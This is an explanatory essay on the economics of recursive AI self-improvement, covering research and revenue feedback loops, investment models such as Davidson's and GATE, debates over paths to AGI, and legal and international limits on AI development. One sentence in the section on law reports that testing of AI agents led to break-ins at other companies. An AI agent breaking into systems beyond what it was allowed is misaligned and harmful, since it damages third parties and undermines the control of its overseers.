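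This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term in several senses. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), two economists pointed out that some writers apply it to any feedback from one model's abilities to the next model. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research that needs no people. By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoided the term and asked how strong the feedback is.

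### How the loop works

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less compute to train a model of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700. The model uses elasticities to describe how such improvements come about, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input.

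Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 100 and researchers add 10 in a year, which is 10% growth. Once it reaches 200, they must add 20 a year to sustain that rate. If research effort stays constant, past discoveries must therefore double the rate of new ones to hold growth steady, which is an elasticity of 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors the elasticity is well below 1, so growth continues only because companies keep increasing their research effort. Studies of AI algorithms have also estimated it to be below 1. The economist Charles Jones published this part of the model in 1995.

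AI adds a second route. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and the model helps researchers find more algorithms. The strength of this route is the product of its two elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself if

f + a × b > 1

Here f is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of discovery, a is the effect of algorithms on capabilities, and b is the effect of capabilities on the rate of discovery. Suppose f is 0, a is 0.5 and b is 1.2. If algorithms become 10% more efficient, the model becomes 5% more capable, which raises the rate of discovery by 6%. The rate would have to rise by 10% to keep growth steady, so growth slows.

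In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design better machines and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that this does not follow. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of digital researchers rises in step with the efficiency of the algorithms. Progress then accelerates only if doubling the research more than doubles the quality of the algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* interprets past estimates as leaving a good chance that it does, though the true gain could be smaller. If doubling the research less than doubles the quality of the algorithms, even fully automated research would slow down on a fixed stock of chips.

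The elasticities can also change. If AI agents lack the judgement to choose good experiments, the people who choose the experiments become the bottleneck, and b falls as the agents improve. Experiments also use compute, which clever researchers can only partly replace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found in their baseline estimate that labour and compute can readily replace each other in AI research. Both later worked on the Cunningham paper, which describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive.

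### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent found

To quantify the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In past data, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 15 points, so gaining one point takes roughly 15% more compute, or algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient.

They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so 15% more research effort makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. Acceleration can sustain itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%, the increase needed to reach the next point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

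The estimate of how much each point raises productivity comes from Anthropic's engineers. In February 2025, when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming agent Claude Code, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

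Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of 0.6. Suppose that hiring and new chips alone would improve algorithms by 10% a year. The better models would then add another 6%, the models after those would add 3.6%, and so on, until the total approached 25%. The loop therefore multiplies the growth from hiring and new chips by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. (Unrounded inputs give a strength of 0.56 and a multiplier of 2.3.) At this strength, AI assistance makes each increase in a research budget produce much more progress, but developers still need those increases, because progress would gradually slow if staff and compute stopped growing.

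Rising spending accounts for much of current AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms, then rounding down. If spending stopped rising, growth would slow to about 4.5-fold a year, and probably further because researchers would have no additional chips for their experiments.

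### How much the estimate depends on thin data

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capabilities. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it concerns engineers' tasks, which are only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain spread over 16 points is about 4% per point, which would put the loop strength below 0.3. The calculation also combines data on two different models, because the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

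But the average may hide a recent rise in the value of a point. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the value is increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that its researchers find the help worth the compute.

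The result is just as sensitive to how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows the gain each index point would need to bring if research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The tenfold figure, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers every stage of training, while the others cover only pretraining. If it is right, and research effort has only been tripling, then 9% a point is more than enough and acceleration has begun. But algorithms might be improving tenfold because AI is already doing some of the research. Total research effort would then be more than tripling, and the same figure would imply a loop strength of about 0.5. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how much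 AI contributes to research inside the companies.

The two lowest figures come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms have improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small training runs and 2.5 for large ones. Many improvements therefore help only developers with a lot of compute. In the extreme case, researchers could discover an excellent algorithm that nobody had enough chips to use, and capabilities would stall until somebody bought more. Cunningham and colleagues more hopefully suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs, and that if compute stopped growing, they would look for ones that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

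One experiment suggests that AI research agents soon stop finding improvements. METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared them with human contributors, whose labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly. The experiment covered a single task, and METR drew the agents' cost curve from one run.

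The July note for METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. When METR asked forecasters in August 2025 how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, the median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records.

### When AI income buys the inputs

In the research loop, compute and data stay fixed. In practice a more capable model brings in more revenue, which its developer can spend on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the condition. With one letter for each elasticity, it becomes

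(a × b) ÷ (1 − f) + y × (t + d) + a × y × (e + k) ÷ (1 − f) > 1

| Letter | Elasticity | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| f | Discovery to existing algorithms | 0 |
| a | Capabilities to algorithms | 0.5 |
| b | Discovery to capabilities | 1.2 |
| t | Capabilities to training compute | 0.5 |
| d | Capabilities to data | 0.2 |
| e | Discovery to compute for experiments | 0.4 |
| k | Discovery to compute for running AI researchers | 0.4 |
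| y | Output to capabilities | 0.3 or 0.4 |

The left-hand term is the research loop. The middle term covers income spent on training compute and data, which improve the next model directly, and the right-hand term covers income spent on research compute, which improves the algorithms first. If y is 0.3, meaning that a 10% improvement in capabilities raises income by about 3%, the terms are 0.6, 0.21 and 0.12. They add up to 0.93, and progress fades without outside help. If y is 0.4, the terms are 0.6, 0.28 and 0.16, which add up to 1.04, and progress accelerates. On these values, the research loop is too weak to sustain itself, but spending the extra income makes up the shortfall when y is about 0.4.

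Output can mean one developer's income or the production of a whole economy. For the economy, y looks very small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over the next three.

For a single developer, y could be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies' revenue has been tripling each year. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year and training compute has grown four- or fivefold, so effective compute has grown about 13-fold a year. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, each 1% of extra effective compute brought in about 0.4% more revenue. Spending that revenue on training compute would add about 0.4 to a research loop of 0.6, for a total of roughly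 1. The 0.4 is probably too high, because revenue also grows when more customers start using existing kinds of model.

The condition also assumes that 1% more income buys 1% more of each input, but the industry as a whole cannot do this while chips are scarce. If 1% more income bought only 0.5% more compute and data, the total would fall from 1.04 to 0.82. The economic loops are also slow, because new revenue adds compute only after someone builds a data centre, whereas researchers can use a better algorithm as soon as they find it.

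Investors still supply much of the money developers spend. Cunningham and colleagues allow y to include money that a developer raises because better models impress investors. This funding strengthens the loop, but a developer that depends on it has not passed the self-financing threshold. Conversely, a developer might pay for every new model out of revenue while each one improved on the last by less.

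### Fast progress on a narrow front

Only the abilities that a model uses in AI research enter the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI might become far better at speeding up training code but hardly any better at managing a project or judging a legal strategy.

Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if the benefit they get from better algorithms does not shrink too quickly. Suppose the research loop totals 1.2, so that algorithms accelerate. If each 1% improvement in algorithms also reduces their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, and their progress slows. This could happen if progress on broad tasks depended on data that better algorithms could not supply, such as the results of business decisions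 that take years to play out.

Even the narrow loop may speed up progress only briefly. Suppose half the cost of training goes on a process that AI is good at improving and half on one that it cannot improve. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and no further improvement to that process could bring the cut above 50%. Some components also have low ceilings. Code that already runs at half a chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement is cheap, such as when making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design costs much more.

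In a narrow acceleration, investors would be paying for rapid technical progress while y, the effect on income, stayed small, so the economic loops would contribute little. The investment might still pay off later. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover, for example, how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

Some of the evidence since September fits the narrow pattern. OpenAI's pretraining loss on code has fallen much faster this year, but general capability indexes show no matching change. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. Yet the best models fell short of an employee in Epoch's November test. The main counterevidence is the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, which covers work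 as varied as architecture and video animation.

An earlier acceleration was also uneven. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up at about the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on working under such tight limits.

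None of these results can show that acceleration sustains itself, because developers' budgets were also growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Outsiders could then calculate the loop strength instead of inferring it from engineers' impressions.

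### How investment responds to automation

The condition with economic loops assumes that income turns into investment. Two older models treat investment in more detail, in very different ways.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. Developers can get it by spending more, using better chips and improving their algorithms. AI speeds up work on chips and algorithms as it automates more research tasks.

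In Davidson's model, investment follows a fixed rule. It jumps once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, the point at which he assumed the world would "wake up" to AI's potential. After that, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples each year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on AI computation doubles about every three years. With human investment alone, the transition takes about 12 years on his best-guess values. Automation cuts that to about five years, and the median across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions is about three.

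Davidson calls these investment assumptions "hacky" and says he did not model anyone's incentives, so his short transition is not evidence that funders would have reason to pay for it. The rule has also turned out to be cautious in one respect. He estimates that automating 20% of tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which implies about $3 trillion for 6%. AI earns only a fraction of that, yet the leading cloud companies' capital spending roughly doubled in 2026. Either investors increased spending earlier than the rule assumed, or AI can already do far more than customers have adopted.

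Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, computing hardware, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital, to give people the best consumption over time. More compute automates more tasks and runs more "digital workers", which raises output and leaves more to invest. Building too fast raises costs, and tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest of the economy.

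The planner invests long before AI earns anything because it foresees the later gains. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, said worldwide investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. The world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even one year could justify enormous investment. For comparison, the hyperscalers are spending about $800 billion in 2026.

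Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap. They first cut the planner's expected benefit from research to a tenth, because a company's discoveries also help its competitors, but initial investment barely changed. They then added a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above any actual level. They conclude that the world may be investing too little, but concede that the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see.

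A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the planner counts every benefit to everyone, so s, the developer's share in the investment rule, is in effect 1. Reducing the expected benefit of research does not change this, because the planner still counts the full value of the work the chips do. *GATE* has no prices, interest rates or competing companies. Its $25 trillion is an estimate of what AI might be worth to humanity, but a company that spent its part of that sum would have to recover it from customers who could choose other suppliers.

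Other simplifications push investment up. The model leaves out data, and it assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task. With its standard settings, it predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Slower growth would leave less output to reinvest.

The feedback in *GATE* is also almost entirely financial. AI raises output, which pays for research, but AI does not do the research. The 9% and 15% figures cover only AI's direct help to researchers. Davidson's model includes both kinds of feedback but fixes investors' reactions in advance. To predict whether AI could finance its own acceleration, a model would need both kinds of feedback and investors who compare expected profit with cost. Its prediction would depend on the share of AI's value that developers keep.

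## Whether profit leads to general intelligence, and whether law can block it

Davidson's model and *GATE* both assume that money spent on AI brings full automation closer. That could be wrong even if AI is very profitable, because customers might pay most for systems that never become general, and governments might stop companies from building what customers want.

### The research that profit leaves out

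François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, made the first objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He expected larger language models to keep paying off and perhaps to automate many jobs, but not to reach AGI. He thought the models mostly reapply memorised patterns, which works while a job stays the same but fails when something new happens. His example was a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco area, which would need new training before it could drive in London.

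Chollet guessed that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. He said its success had led companies to stop publishing their best research, and language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for every other approach. He thought progress had been faster around 2015, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI but explored more directions. His point about publishing is easier to check than his estimate of the delay. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-3 on the transformer, which Google had published. Secrecy lets a developer keep more of a discovery's value, but it also stops outsiders from building on the discovery.

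Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has a similar complaint. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he called the field "subject to bandwagons and fashions". He thinks intelligence comes from acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, whereas a language model learns from records of what people have said. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* quotes him blaming this loss of direction partly on AI's growth into a huge industry.

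*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, game developer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, gave a more specific economic argument in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He said the big laboratories are "so locked into a product" that they cannot pursue an approach whose results get worse before they get better.

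Oak Lab wants a network that keeps learning while people use it. At present, updating a whole network on one new example damages what the network already knows. Sutton and Javed propose giving each of the network's internal numbers its own learning speed, which the system would also learn. Most of the network would then barely change with each new example. They would also keep adding new, randomly set units, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. Javed doubts that a developer could add all this to a finished model rather than train a new one from scratch.

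A developer might reasonably refuse to fund a new method. Suppose it can spend $2 billion on its existing models, with an 80% chance of a return next year, or on a new method with a 20% chance of a return in eight years. At a 15% cost of capital, success would have to bring in about $2.9 billion for the first project to break even, and about $31 billion for the second. AGI would presumably be worth far more than that, but competitors could copy the method, and the new income would partly replace what the developer already earns from language models.

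However, early research of this kind is cheap. Oak Lab plans to begin with a small team. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, a team of 20 would need $20 million a year, and a thousandth of what the hyperscalers are spending in 2026 would pay for 40 such teams. Investors are also willing to back researchers who have left large companies. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has co-founded Discovery Loop, which raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). That would pay for 60 such teams for a year. 钟 (2026), in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, reports that Sutton's former student David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, has started a company with a similar approach. 钟 sees the search for AGI moving from big laboratories to start-ups.

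Dean, Sutton and Silver are famous, so their success in raising money is weak evidence that an unknown researcher with the same idea could do so. High salaries for work on language models may also draw away the people such a project needs. But large language models were also unfashionable in 2020, and Google's laboratories took them up within about two years of GPT-3. If a new method worked on a small budget, large companies would probably copy it. Commerce may therefore delay an alternative route to AGI without blocking it, and the delay would be longest for a method that shows no advantage until someone spends heavily on trying it.

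### Whether customers pay for generality

Even without a new method, developers might find that reliable tools for particular jobs earn more than general models do. Suppose a separate AI product costs $50 million to build for each kind of job, while a general model costs $10 billion plus $5 million to adapt it to each kind. Serving the 100 most lucrative kinds of job would cost $5 billion with separate products and $10.5 billion with the general model. Serving 1,000 kinds would cost $50 billion with separate products and $15 billion with the general model. The general model is cheaper once a developer serves more than about 220 kinds of job.

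That advantage depends on the general model being cheap to adapt. If each job needed $45 million of extra training data and testing, the general model would cost $55 billion for 1,000 kinds of job, and separate products would be the better investment. A company that only wanted to process insurance claims would prefer a narrow product in either case, though it might build that product on someone else's general model and so help pay for that model.

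Today's sales favour generality. The leading developers sell the same models for programming, writing and analysis, and most buyers have kept paying more for better closed models when cheaper open ones were available. Coding agents are unusually useful products for a company that wants AGI, because they bring in revenue and help its own researchers run experiments. They could also help Oak Lab, so some of the money spent on language models could lower the cost of searching for a replacement for them.

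Investors may reward generality before customers do. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Merchant recalls Altman telling an audience in 2019 that OpenAI had no plan for making revenue. Altman had told investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Merchant regards the promise of AGI as a way to attract investment, staff and business customers. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls such promises "deep hype" because they concern a future too distant and vague for anyone to check them now.

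This supports the case that investors will keep funding AGI, but weakens the case that their money leads to progress towards it. Investors who cannot tell a step towards AGI from a better office tool will pay for either, and a developer can present an office tool as a step towards AGI.

### How to tell the two views apart

In 2024, Patel asked Chollet whether a model that scored 80% on ARC within a year would put AI on track for AGI. Chollet replied, "Quite possibly, yes," provided that nobody had trained the model on material designed to anticipate the puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Willison quotes Chollet as saying in response that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

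The result counts against Chollet's claim that language models lead away from AGI, because a commercial developer reached the score within six months by extending a language model. The result did not fully meet his condition, since OpenAI had trained o3 on some of ARC's public puzzles. The score also took 172 times as much compute as a lower-compute setting of the same model. Chollet had said that a system would need some form of deliberate search as well as memory, and o3's training arguably added that search. Still, OpenAI had a commercial reason to pay for the addition.

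Sutton's objection calls for a different test, because a model could solve unfamiliar puzzles and still learn nothing lasting from its work. An employer could give a model a job for six months and change some of the rules halfway through, without letting the developer retrain it. If Sutton is right, the model will keep repeating mistakes that a new employee would soon stop making, unless someone writes every correction into its instructions. If models came to pass this test as a by-product of commercial development, his case that companies are neglecting something essential would be much weaker.

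Developers could also publish what it costs to bring a model up to professional standard in each new occupation. Suppose the first occupation takes 5,000 expert examples at $200 each, or $1 million. If the fiftieth takes only 100 examples, or $20,000, skills are carrying over and commercial work is producing generality. If the fiftieth also takes 5,000, the developer is building a collection of narrow products inside one model. Revenue could rise in either case, so it does not show which is happening. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence for generality, but outsiders do not know how much developers trained their models on similar projects.

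A model that could do nearly all cognitive work would be AGI even if Chollet preferred to call it automation. His distinction still affects the economics because jobs change, and if each change required new training data, developers would have to keep paying to maintain the model's performance.

### Whether a society can refuse a profitable technology

The second objection is that a technology can be feasible and profitable and still not get built. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reject this objection in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to join.

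Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, whoever the inventors are. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium, on different continents. The computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Societies can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, but they cannot give up one that offers a large and immediate advantage. The United States was able to restrain nuclear power because it could burn coal or gas instead. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is too advantageous to give up, because a tool can do only as much as the worker using it. Even with a better vacuum cleaner, a cleaner can work in only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

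Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor was essential, but nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case does not show what happens when governments try to stop an invention. The point about substitutes also partly weakens the conclusion, because people would be an obvious substitute for the first AGI. A country that refused it would at first lose only AGI's advantage in cost and speed, though that advantage would grow as AI became cheaper.

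Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought" and that people make real choices despite them. She lists valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccines. She also describes inventions that were slow to develop although nobody opposed them. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

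One of Grace's examples is the American regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, so a vaccine's value to humanity, V in the investment rule, was large. But s was small, because most of those deaths were in poor countries that could pay a drug company very little. The ban shows that a technology can be blocked out of caution despite a strong humanitarian case, but it is weaker evidence that one can be blocked despite a strong commercial case.

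Human cloning is a better example of restraint without a world government, because many countries have avoided it with little explicit coordination. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. At a 15% cost of capital, a dollar that arrives in 25 years is worth about three cents today, so investors did give up very little. A new AI model, by contrast, can earn money within weeks.

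The examples from Mechanize are also imperfect evidence. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as something many countries built despite efforts to limit them. But more than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have them, and others that could build them have chosen not to. Governments also built them for military reasons, with no prospect of commercial profit. The case suggests that a few powerful states will pursue a decisive technology, but that controls on scarce materials and agreements between states can keep the number of builders small.

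The other modern example is strong encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s by treating it as a munition. The effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Published AI models can spread in the same way, but the $60 billion cluster needed to train a larger model cannot be downloaded, and its chips depend on ASML's machines. Governments would therefore find it easier to stop the next large training run than to restrict encryption, at least until better algorithms made such runs cheap.

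Barnett and colleagues concede that governments can delay a technology. A ten-year delay may not matter much over a century, but for an investor who requires 15% a year, it cuts the present value of the eventual income by three-quarters, which can be enough to stop the project. The order of inventions may also be less fixed than they suggest. Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in a reply to their essay that people can steer which technologies arrive first.

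Rivalry does not always prevent restraint either. Grace imagines two players who can each build a dangerous AI. Each player who builds loses 1. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10. If there is no disaster and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other. A player who builds alone therefore loses 1 on average, so neither wants to go first. But if one builds, the other does better to build too, losing 6 on average instead of 10.

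On these invented numbers, both players would build whatever the other did if the chance of disaster fell below 45%. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at only 5% to 10%. But losing everything is surely more than ten times as bad as paying for a project. If the disaster meant a loss of 100 for each player, a risk of just over 8% would be enough to make restraint worthwhile for a player who trusted the other to hold back. Danger can therefore be an incentive barrier, but only for people who believe in it and expect to suffer from it themselves.

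### Law and liability as costs

Laws can give developers a reason to be cautious, whatever they believe. A fine raises C in the investment rule, and a delay lowers the present value of income. But a developer that obeys a ban cannot take the step, however much it is willing to pay.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, 2026). At their third-quarter sales rates, the maximum would be about $2 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising, so it could owe more than $10 billion for the same offence.

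Such fines would hurt developers, but they are small compared with the returns at stake. In the earlier example, a $10 billion step had to create $200 billion in value, twenty times its cost. If the developer were certain to be fined $2 billion, the step would have to create $240 billion. If the developer saw only a 10% chance of the fine, it would have to create $204 billion.

Losing access to the European market would cost much more than a fine. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's sales, exclusion would cost it about $13.6 billion a year in revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine. The law may have less effect on models that a company uses only for its own research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption covers the testing that recently led to break-ins at other companies.

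Liability has no fixed limit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. If its developer had to pay in full, the expected cost would be $10 billion, which would double the cost of a $10 billion step. But a developer worth $100 billion could pay no more than that before going bankrupt, so its expected loss would be $1 billion, and the victims would bear the rest. Requiring developers to insure against the damage in advance would shift some of that cost back to them, if any insurer would take the risk.

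Actual payments have been far smaller. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, a November 2026 article in The Rio Times. That was a large sum for authors to win, but it is about 9% of one quarter's revenue at Anthropic's latest rate and did not give the company a reason to stop training models.

### What an international agreement could change

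In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

If checks delayed every developer by three months, each would lose about 3.4% of the present value of a model's income, assuming a 15% cost of capital. If the checks delayed only one developer, it could lose its whole lead, since GPT-5 was ahead of its rivals for only about three months. Developers could therefore lose much less by being cautious under an international agreement than under a national law.

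Stopping training altogether by agreement would be harder. In the earlier example of two competing developers, either could gain $6 billion by breaking a joint promise not to train. A fine of 3% of turnover would cancel that gain only for a company with a turnover of at least $200 billion. Deterring a smaller company would require the threat of a larger penalty, the loss of a major market or a cut in its supply of chips.

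The United States would have to take part, because its companies train the strongest models. On 19 November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His opposition lowers the legal costs that American developers expect in the next few years. It gives less assurance to those financing data centres, because chips installed in 2027 should still be in use in 2032, under a later president.

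Institutions can also slow the returns from AI without any new law. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital might need to retrain staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes before relying on a model, even one that is already accurate enough.

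If such changes delayed a model's income by five years, that income's present value would halve at a 15% cost of capital. A developer would then need twice as much value from the model to justify the same spending, whereas the certain $2 billion fine raised the requirement by only a fifth. Slow institutions would hold back AI research less, because a developer can give its own researchers a new coding agent as soon as it works.
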